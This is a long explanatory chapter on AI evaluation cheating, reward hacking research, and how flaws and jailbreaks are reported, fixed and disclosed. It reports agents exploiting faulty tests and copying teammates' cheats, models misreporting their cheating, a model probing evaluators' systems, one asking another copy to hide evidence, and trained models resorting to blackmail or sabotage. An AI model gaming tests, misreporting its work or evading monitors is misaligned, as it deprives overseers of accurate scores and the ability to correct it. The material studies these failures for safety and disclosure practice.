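### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents a choice close to the one between testing and cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that included a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent that found the flaw could report it or exploit it.

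The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting a new agent for each session and round. Most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy.

Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. The sentence didn't permit cheating, which was still against the rules. It only told the agents what the measure was, so the result is a direct demonstration of Goodhart's law.

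Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat had an even larger effect.

| Model | Agents that cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This probably doesn't mean that Claude models are immune to copying cheats, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model did so far more often than an OpenAI model.

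Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying among Luna agents fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. Agents probably treated an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why changing the label changed their behaviour. They were probably also stuck on a test that no correct program could pass until they found code in the record that passed it, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

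Warnings were much more effective before the system had accepted a cheat's false score than after. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. In another experiment, where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see six neighbours' work. With no labels on any submission, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment within one long conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most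 of the carry-over therefore seems to come from what is still in the conversation, so clearing the conversation may be an easy precaution.

In most of the experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The results show how easily cheating can spread once it starts, but not how often it starts in real teams of agents.

### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

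Cheating in training may do more than produce a false score. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. They found that they could mostly prevent this spread by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it no longer breaks a rule. The model still learns to cheat under this technique, which is called inoculation prompting.

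Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether developers could instil this idea in advance. They trained Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. Some training runs had no remedy. In others, the prompt said that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour here. For a third group, they first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents, mixed with ordinary text, that presented reward hacking as a kind of testing that helps developers find and fix flaws.

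They then scored each model on ten measures of misbehaviour and averaged the results. Eight measures came from an automated auditor that played out 101 scenarios. The other two tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

Models trained with the prompt scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The documents made misbehaviour worse. On a scale where higher means more misbehaviour, the five runs that learned to cheat with no remedy scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four runs that began with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. If the documents had no effect, those four runs would have the four highest scores only 1 time in 126.

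Before the coding training, the model described reward hacking favourably, held to that view when challenged, and approved of its own cheating answers. A developer who only asked the model for its opinion would have concluded that the documents had worked.

Documents can influence later training in other cases. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 more documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. After learning to cheat, the model gave noticeably more consequentialist answers to moral questions. They suggest that documents can create a new association but can't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns from ordinary text. The documents may have strengthened that link by mentioning reward hacking so often. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested only one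 model and one set of problems, and a larger or better-written set of documents might override the old association.

Evidence for the prompt is also mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated Anthropic's experiments with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some runs. The researchers also tried six versions of the prompt on a small model and saw no benefit from the permissive ones. The version that asked the model to cheat produced the most misbehaviour on average. But they trained only one model per version, and when a reader questioned the result, they agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. The result is a reason to repeat the experiment, but it is weaker evidence than the five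 runs per condition in *Shallow Beliefs*.

More seriously, the misbehaviour may only seem to have gone. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour, such as code with hidden security flaws, and applied several remedies, including inoculation prompts. The models looked fine on standard questions, but the misbehaviour came back when a question resembled the training material.

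One remedy was to mix the insecure code with harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked it to format them as Python code. With inoculation prompts, the prompt itself could trigger the misbehaviour, and so could a harmless instruction of a similar form or even one with the opposite meaning. A developer might therefore bring back the misbehaviour by telling the finished model not to do something.

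Dubiński and colleagues trained models to imitate examples, which is simpler than training them with rewards. The effect was weaker but still present when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, as they would in the training of a commercial model. They still think inoculation prompts may be worth using, as long as developers don't treat a clean result on standard tests as proof that the problem is gone. Testers can check whether it remains by adding details from the training tasks to their questions, much as the West Virginia researchers took the cars out of the laboratory.

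### Judging purpose from conduct

BenchJack's exploits have to be ones a cheating model could use, so a grader that saw only the submission couldn't tell whether the exploit was used to test the measure or to cheat on it.

For some decisions, it doesn't matter why a model exploited a flaw in a test. CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. NIST explains that violating the evaluator's intent counts as cheating, whatever the model intended. An evaluator who wants an accurate score should discard a false pass even if the model got it by mistake.

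Purpose matters more to someone deciding whether to retrain a model, ban a tester or bring a prosecution. Investigators can often infer a person's purpose from what they did before and after the exploit. Volkswagen's software behaved differently during tests, which is hard to explain innocently. The false statements in Uber's agreements are strong evidence that someone wanted to hide a theft. CertiK's withdrawals are more ambiguous, because either a reckless tester or a thief who lost his nerve might have returned the money.

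An AI model's written reasoning and its later account of what it did are unreliable evidence of whether it cheated on a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked in its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, models didn't consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

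In one of these tests, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. A hired penetration tester might have tried the same thing, but under a contract and with a report at the end. AISI deliberately uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. It didn't need to establish intent before judging the action out of bounds and securing its systems further.

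Permission, disclosure, gain and claim are therefore a better basis for judgement than a model's account of itself, but Goodhart's law applies to them too. A company can publish a minor flaw to look open while hiding a serious one. A model rewarded for admitting to cheating may learn to admit only what a monitor would have caught. METR noted that the incidents OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was still visible, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

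## How a reported flaw is fixed or accepted

When someone reports a flaw, the system's owner has to check the report, decide whether to act on it, and make sure that any repair works and lasts. Software companies can follow the international standard ISO/IEC 30111 for this work. AI developers go through the same steps, but they can rarely repair a model as precisely as they could repair a program.

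### From receipt to regression test

The current edition of the standard, from ISO/IEC (2019), divides the handling of a flaw into six phases: preparation, receipt, verification, development of a remedy, release and post-release. Much of the standard concerns preparation. A company should have a single address or web form for reports, a list of contacts for each product, and someone, preferably a manager, with authority to make decisions. Its internal policy should include a target schedule for repairs. The standard is voluntary, and it covers flaws found by the company's own staff as well as those reported by outsiders.

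Suppose a customer of the online shop in the refund example reports that the chatbot told her a stranger's home address after she mistyped her order number. The shop logs the report, thanks her the same day and starts triage, which means discarding invalid reports and ranking the rest. This one ranks near the top because anyone could collect addresses by typing in random order numbers. An engineer reproduces the failure on a copy of the shop with made-up customers and traces it to the function that looks up orders, which checks that the order number exists but not that the order belongs to the person asking.

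The chatbot team received the report, but the team that runs the order system is responsible for the repair. Until it is ready, the shop turns off order lookup in the chatbot. The order team adds the missing check, searches for the same mistake elsewhere and finds it on the returns page. The engineer then retests with the original request, some variations and a batch of ordinary requests. The team saves the attack as a regression test, which runs automatically whenever anyone changes the code. Four months later, a developer rewrites the lookup function to make it faster and leaves out the check, but the test fails and the change is blocked before it reaches customers.

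Searching for related cases can take much more work than dealing with the first one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search after its Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic reported three incidents in July. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

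The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known cases again is a sensible check, but with only four, a search that caught just 60% of such incidents would still have about a 13% chance (0.6^4) of finding them all.

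Owners also need to check that a safeguard keeps working after release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". A daily test with a few forbidden requests might have exposed the gap within a week, depending on its cause.

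### Choosing a remedy for a model

A patch can remove a fault in the code around a model. If the problem is the model's own behaviour, the developer can add a filter, train the model further, restrict who may use it or withdraw it. The speeds below are approximate.

| Remedy | Speed | Main side effect | How narrowly it fixes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to ordinary code | Hours to months, plus the time users take to install it | May break something that relied on the old behaviour | Removes one identified fault |
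| Filter | Days to weeks | Blocks some harmless requests | Stops requests that resemble known attacks, but leaves the model as it was |
| More training | Often weeks or longer | May change unrelated behaviour | Makes a behaviour less likely, with no guarantee in unfamiliar situations |
| Reduced access | Hours to days | Shuts out legitimate users | Limits who can exploit the flaw |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Everyone loses the product | Stops harmful and harmless use alike |

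Anthropic used two of these remedies in the Fable 5 dispute. It withdrew the model within hours and restored it 19 days later with a new filter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. When the filter blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and users see a notice, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. This fallback is much more useful than a refusal to a programmer who needs help with an ordinary bug.

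Filters block harmless requests partly because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest stops 95 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter that catches 99% but wrongly blocks 1% stops 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Blocking about 9,000 more harmless requests to stop four more dangerous ones could be justified if the four concern biological weapons, but not if they concern rude jokes.

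Anthropic deliberately built a safety margin into Fable 5's hacking filters. It sorts requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, and the filters block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. This means they block some harmless requests, but someone who finds a small gap in the filters is more likely to reach something in that harmless margin than something dangerous.

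The company makes the same choice in biology. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in October that even after months of work on the filters, "having very low false negatives means having significant false positives". He added that biologists joke about the restrictions and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the statement.

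More training changes the model itself, so it may also help against attacks that nobody has listed. But training can affect any of the model's behaviour, so the developer has to repeat its other tests. Even if the model passes a retest, the misbehaviour may return in a different setting, as it did in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. Testers therefore need to vary the setting of an attack as well as its wording.

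Restricting access leaves a flaw in place but keeps most people from reaching it. Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and offered them only to selected partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He says the delay gave many companies time to secure their systems, but that Anthropic lost a significant part of its several-month lead. He was defending the company against a critic, but a delay that long would have reduced any developer's sales.

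Developers can combine these remedies. The shop turned off order lookup before writing the patch, and an AI developer can restrict a model for a few days while it builds a filter. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, because the developer cannot switch off copies that people have downloaded.

### Deciding not to fix a flaw

Sometimes an owner decides to live with a known flaw, which practitioners call accepting the risk, and this can be sensible. If a flaw costs a shop £30 each time it occurs and occurs 40 times a year, the annual loss is £1,200, and a £15,000 repair would take more than 12 years to pay for itself. But this calculation is sound only if the owner bears the whole loss. A flaw that exposes customers' addresses may cost the shop nothing until somebody complains, so a company that counts only its own losses will accept too many risks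 to other people.

A good record of an accepted risk includes the reason for the decision, who is responsible for it, a review date and any compensating measures, which limit the harm while the flaw remains. After the refund repair, for example, the shop's chatbot still treated customers' claims that a manager had approved something as true. The shop could accept this because further instructions had made the chatbot only slightly less likely to do this. The compensating measure is the refund function, which checks the order record independently. The head of customer service is responsible for the decision and will review it in six months, or sooner if the chatbot gets a new function.

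The condition about new functions may matter more than the date. If the shop later lets the chatbot change delivery addresses, the check on refunds won't protect parcels. Without a written record, the developer who adds that function may not know about the weakness.

Software companies often publish lists of "known issues" with a new release so that users can avoid or work around them. System cards, the reports that AI developers publish about their models, partly serve the same purpose. In the system card for GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI warned that the UK AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks like those it had already reported.

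Anthropic published an entry of this kind when it announced changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, Opus 5, because such knowledge can help make medicines or weapons. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", and that it was committed to closing the gap by giving trusted researchers access. The notice includes a reason, a compensating measure and a plan. A public notice doesn't need to name the employee responsible, although the internal record should. The larger weakness is that the commitment has no date, so a laboratory can't tell whether to wait or buy something else.

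Excessive blocking is an easy flaw to admit, since customers would discover it within minutes. A company has more reasons to keep quiet about a weakness that attackers could use, and some of those reasons are legitimate.

### Reports that get no answer

An owner can also leave a flaw in place by never deciding what to do about the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak for a model from xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The company's bounty rules exclude problems with a model's behaviour and tell people to email them to a safety address. Barton-Cooper emailed that address and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the only reply was automated.

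This is only the finder's account. xAI may have fixed the problem without replying, but the finder had no way to know. ISO/IEC 30111 recommends a single point of entry for reports and timely communication with the people who send them, and xAI appears to have provided only the point of entry.

Google keeps jailbreaks out of its bounty programme, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and directs people to the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One is a thumbs-down button that offers labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and sends no acknowledgement. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, with a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works.

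They also dispute Google's premise, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic built the Fable 5 filter in less than three weeks, which supports their point about speed. Google is right that such a filter doesn't remove the model's underlying weakness, and that removing it could take years. That may be a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it is a poor reason to have no way to report one, because a company can block the reported technique and leave the deeper problem to its researchers.

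Developers may also stay silent because they fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". As evidence that developers worry about liability, the two point to OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash.

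The testimony shows that a developer cared about liability, but not that any developer ignored an email because of it. Ignoring a report would also be a weak defence, since the finder keeps a copy and the automated reply proves that it arrived. Fear of liability may have more effect inside the company, where an engineer who rates a flaw "critical" in writing creates a more damaging document than the original email. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody rate the flaw at all.

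Better connections help, but even the developers that listen to FAR.AI, Gleave's non-profit, set their own timetables for fixing flaws and don't guarantee that they will fix them.

Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, have a different reason for not answering. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Jacob Bachmeyer wrote that many projects now throw away reports written by AI, and that most maintainers have probably stopped telling senders when a report is invalid. The message was a reply to a company called ROI AI, which had argued that AI agents could easily filter security reports. Bachmeyer objected that a filter might discard a genuine flaw, and that the model doing the filtering might be the same one that had invented the bogus report. (Bachmeyer also suspected that ROI AI's messages were themselves the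 work of a machine.)

Both have a point. A maintainer with 200 unread reports is already missing real flaws, so an imperfect filter could still help, especially if it ranks reports instead of deleting them.

### When finds outrun repairs

A backlog grows whenever valid reports arrive faster than people can deal with them. If a project receives 15 a month and fixes 10, it has 60 waiting after a year, and a new report at the back of the queue will wait six months. Fixing the most severe flaws first is sensible, but the minor ones may then never get fixed.

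The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attributes most of the increase to AI, Clubic reported that month. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled. Because the share is so small, a team that could predict which vulnerabilities attackers will choose could safely postpone most of its repairs.

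A large company can speed up its repairs. KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Its customers then had to install the fixes, and those that test every update first may now have a backlog of their own.

Smaller projects have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The true share could be higher, because some of the reports may have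 been recent and a maintainer can repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.

Even so, just checking 4,866 reports would take one expert about 2,400 to 9,700 hours, or roughly one to five working years, if each report takes the half-hour to two hours that Pesoli and colleagues assume. Writing and testing the fixes would take more time. A company that uses AI to find flaws on this scale could help more by sending a tested patch with each report, or by paying someone to write one, than by finding another thousand flaws.

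Bachmeyer pointed out that keeping a flaw confidential while working on it requires effort from maintainers, which can delay the patch.

### METR's review of a safety argument

A developer's argument that its models are safe can also have flaws, which outsiders can report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend, on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Two others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

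METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

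The reviewers had thus accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This matters because models keep becoming more capable. If limited capabilities are the main reason for the low rating, Anthropic needs to reopen the question with each stronger model, as the shop must whenever its chatbot gets a new function. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

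The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They checked the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test any models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback without altering any conclusion.

An earlier exchange came closer to the cycle of repair and retest. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the section of Anthropic's February report on the risks of using AI to automate research. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and METR promised another update if the final text materially affected its opinion. Even the updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim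 that the risk was very low.

METR reviewed the subject again in November, with much more access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a threshold works like the review date on an accepted risk, so a developer that doesn't notice its models have crossed it may keep relying on an outdated decision.

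Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied publicly to METR's November findings (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, along with new safety measures. He accepted that the company's extensive redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the redacted details could have shown competitors how to speed up their own research.

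## Who is told about a flaw, and when

McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions as a way to keep useful details from competitors. People who find flaws similarly have to worry about attackers, who can use the same details that help an owner repair a flaw. The customer who saw a stranger's address in the shop's chatbot told only the shop. She could instead have kept quiet, given the shop a deadline to fix the flaw, or posted the trick online that evening.

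### Silence, private reports, deadlines and publication

Saying nothing is safest for a finder who has no safe harbour, and it doesn't alert attackers. But the shop can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, so the flaw stays open until someone else finds it, and that person may use it to collect customers' addresses.

A private report lets the owner fix the flaw first and decide when, or whether, to tell anyone. This works well when the owner is diligent. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that Google's security researchers left the timing to vendors for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

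Coordinated disclosure adds a date. The finder tells the owner first and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay, called an embargo. (Project Zero reserves the term for the older arrangement, in which the vendor chose the date.)

Publishing a flaw immediately tells everyone about it, including attackers. The case for doing so is strongest when attackers are already using the flaw, or when users can protect themselves by switching something off. The shop's customers couldn't remove their addresses from its order system, so a public post would mostly have helped thieves.

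The right length for an embargo depends on how soon an attacker would find the flaw anyway. Suppose that takes m days on average and is equally likely to happen on any day. The chance that an attacker finds the flaw within t days is then

1 − e^(−t/m)

If m is 1,000 days, the risk is about 9% over a 90-day embargo and 3% over a 30-day embargo, so the longer embargo adds little risk and leaves more time to test the repair. If m is 100 days, the risks rise to 59% and 26%, respectively.

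A shorter deadline reduces the risk only if it speeds up the repair. Suppose m is 100 days and the owner needs 60 days to fix the flaw. If everyone keeps the flaw secret until then, there is a 45% chance that an attacker finds it before it is fixed. If the finder publishes on day 30 and the owner still takes 60 days, the details are available to every attacker for the 30 days before the fix. But if the deadline makes the owner finish in 30 days, the risk falls to 26%.

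### Coordinators, CVE numbers and the 90-day deadline

A flaw in a shared component can affect hundreds of products, and one finder can't negotiate with every company that sells them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated between finders and vendors since 1988. It receives reports, brings the affected vendors together, arranges the embargo and publishes an advisory once there is a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system.

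ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's side of disclosure, including how to receive reports and what to put in an advisory. Its companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers repair.

Since 1999, publicly known vulnerabilities have also had catalogue numbers, called CVE numbers after the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system. MITRE runs the system and authorises other organisations to issue numbers for their own areas. For example, the Apache Software Foundation issues numbers for its own projects, and a finder who disagrees with it can appeal to MITRE (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024). Security teams can use the number to check whether the flaw in a news story is the one their scanner found.

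Project Zero made the 90-day deadline well known. By July 2025 it had recorded 2,131 reports with that deadline, and had published 95 of them before users had a patch. In February 2015 it began to allow a 14-day extension for fixes that were nearly ready. After that, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures, and they don't show how a two-person volunteer project would cope, but they are good evidence that deadlines changed the behaviour of vendors that had been slow.

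From 2021, Project Zero waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details, so that users could install the update. In July 2025 it added an early notice, which names the vendor, the product and the date of the report within about a week of the team reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explains the reason using chip drivers. When a chip maker fixes a driver, phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in its own update. With an early notice, the phone maker knows to expect the fix.

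Attackers can also learn from the notice where to look. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier said he had "mixed feelings" about the change. Project Zero answers that all complex software has flaws, so naming a product reveals little. That argument was more convincing when a search took an expert months. The name is more useful to an attacker who can have an AI agent search the product overnight.

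### The 2026 dispute over embargoes

When flaws are easier to find, several people are also more likely to find the same one during an embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026), Stanley told other open-source maintainers that he was tempted to assume anyone could find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop working on such flaws in secret. He also suspected that AI companies train on their users' conversations, so a maintainer who asks a chatbot to help patch an embargoed flaw might leak it. He didn't know how long such a leak would take to matter.

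Other maintainers had evidence that different people were finding the same flaws. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, replied that perhaps a third of its valid security bugs were now reported more than once. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let customers of an online shop check out for zero dollars. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

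Under the Linux kernel project's new rules, people who find a kernel flaw with AI should report it directly to the maintainers of that code instead of the private security list. The reason given in the new documentation is that several researchers keep finding the same flaws at the same time, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware.

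Samba's figure also means that about two-thirds of its valid bugs had been reported only once. Some of those may be hard to find, and an embargo still protects them. Duplicate reports are a better reason to end a particular embargo early than to abandon embargoes. Bachmeyer suggested something similar in the exchange with ROI AI, which had argued that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers.

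AI has also strengthened one argument for embargoes. Anand used a language model to turn the published patches for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Bagnall concluded that it now matters more for everyone who ships the same code to release the patch at the same time, which they can do only if they prepare it in private. He added that projects may need different rules, because some programs update themselves overnight while others need a team of engineers to plan each upgrade.

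Both sides can cite "Dirty Frag", a Linux flaw from May. Its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had agreed on a five-day embargo with the companies and groups that distribute Linux. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. The embargo failed to keep the flaw secret, but the early publication also left users worse off.

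The largest change came on 13 November, when Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not it had been fixed. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the number at 90 for now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The policy drops the extra 30 days for installing updates, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, and it also drops the 14-day extension. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to argue with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed. Exceptions remain for flaws that attackers are already using, which the team publishes after seven days, and for rare cases where early publication would cause very widespread harm. It has granted the latter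 exception five times in 12 years.

Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). They also feared having to fix the bugs Project Zero reported before more severe ones from people who set no deadline. Project Zero responded with the staged timetable.

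The first of those worries is more serious than it used to be. Project Zero long maintained that publishing an unfixed flaw did little harm, because turning its reports into an attack took skill and time. If a model can now build an exploit from a patch in half an hour, it can probably build one from a detailed report too. AI has therefore made both publishing early and waiting riskier, and the new policy will help users only if vendors get faster.

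In the same week, Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports made on or after 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator.

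The two policies differ on two points. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a date, because a severe flaw is no easier for attackers to find. But it can do more damage once found, so Anthropic has good reason to want it fixed sooner. Anthropic still waits about 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. The wait won't stop a skilled attacker with a good model, but it may slow less capable ones while users update.

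Maintainers will bear most of the burden. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins warning that they will eventually "burn out and give up". By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed to open-source projects, according to its public dashboard. The company promises to agree a pace with each project before sending large batches, and to include a possible patch where it can. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that it also gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the old 90-day deadline. This suggests that Anthropic doubts whether many maintainers could meet the new deadline.

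### What is different about a jailbreak

An embargo on a software flaw usually ends when the vendor ships a patch, but an embargo on a jailbreak often has no clear end, because someone who reads about a blocked jailbreak may be able to revive it with small changes. Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a fix works. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a model that runs on its developer's servers usually can't see which version they are using, and can't reproduce the problem after a change.

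Hosting also has the advantage that a developer can update the model for every user at once, so there is no period when attackers can study the patch while customers put off installing it.

One jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Longpre and Appel warn that such "transferable" flaws make it riskier to publish before everyone has a fix. If the finder tells one developer and that developer publishes its fix, the others learn about the flaw at the same time as the attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

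Publishing a flaw can also teach people how to misuse it. A typical Project Zero report describes one part of an attack, but a working jailbreak may need only copying and pasting, and a screenshot of the model's answer may itself contain dangerous instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Warnings are also less useful to the people at risk. A company that hears about a flaw in its mail server can disconnect the server, but people can't do much to protect themselves from an attack that a stranger plans with a chatbot.

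For these reasons, the exact prompts and answers should stay private longer than the details of most software flaws. The same reasons don't justify withholding the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and the developer took seven weeks to block it. Customers and governments can use that information, and an attacker gains almost nothing from it.

### Confidentiality agreements and missing channels

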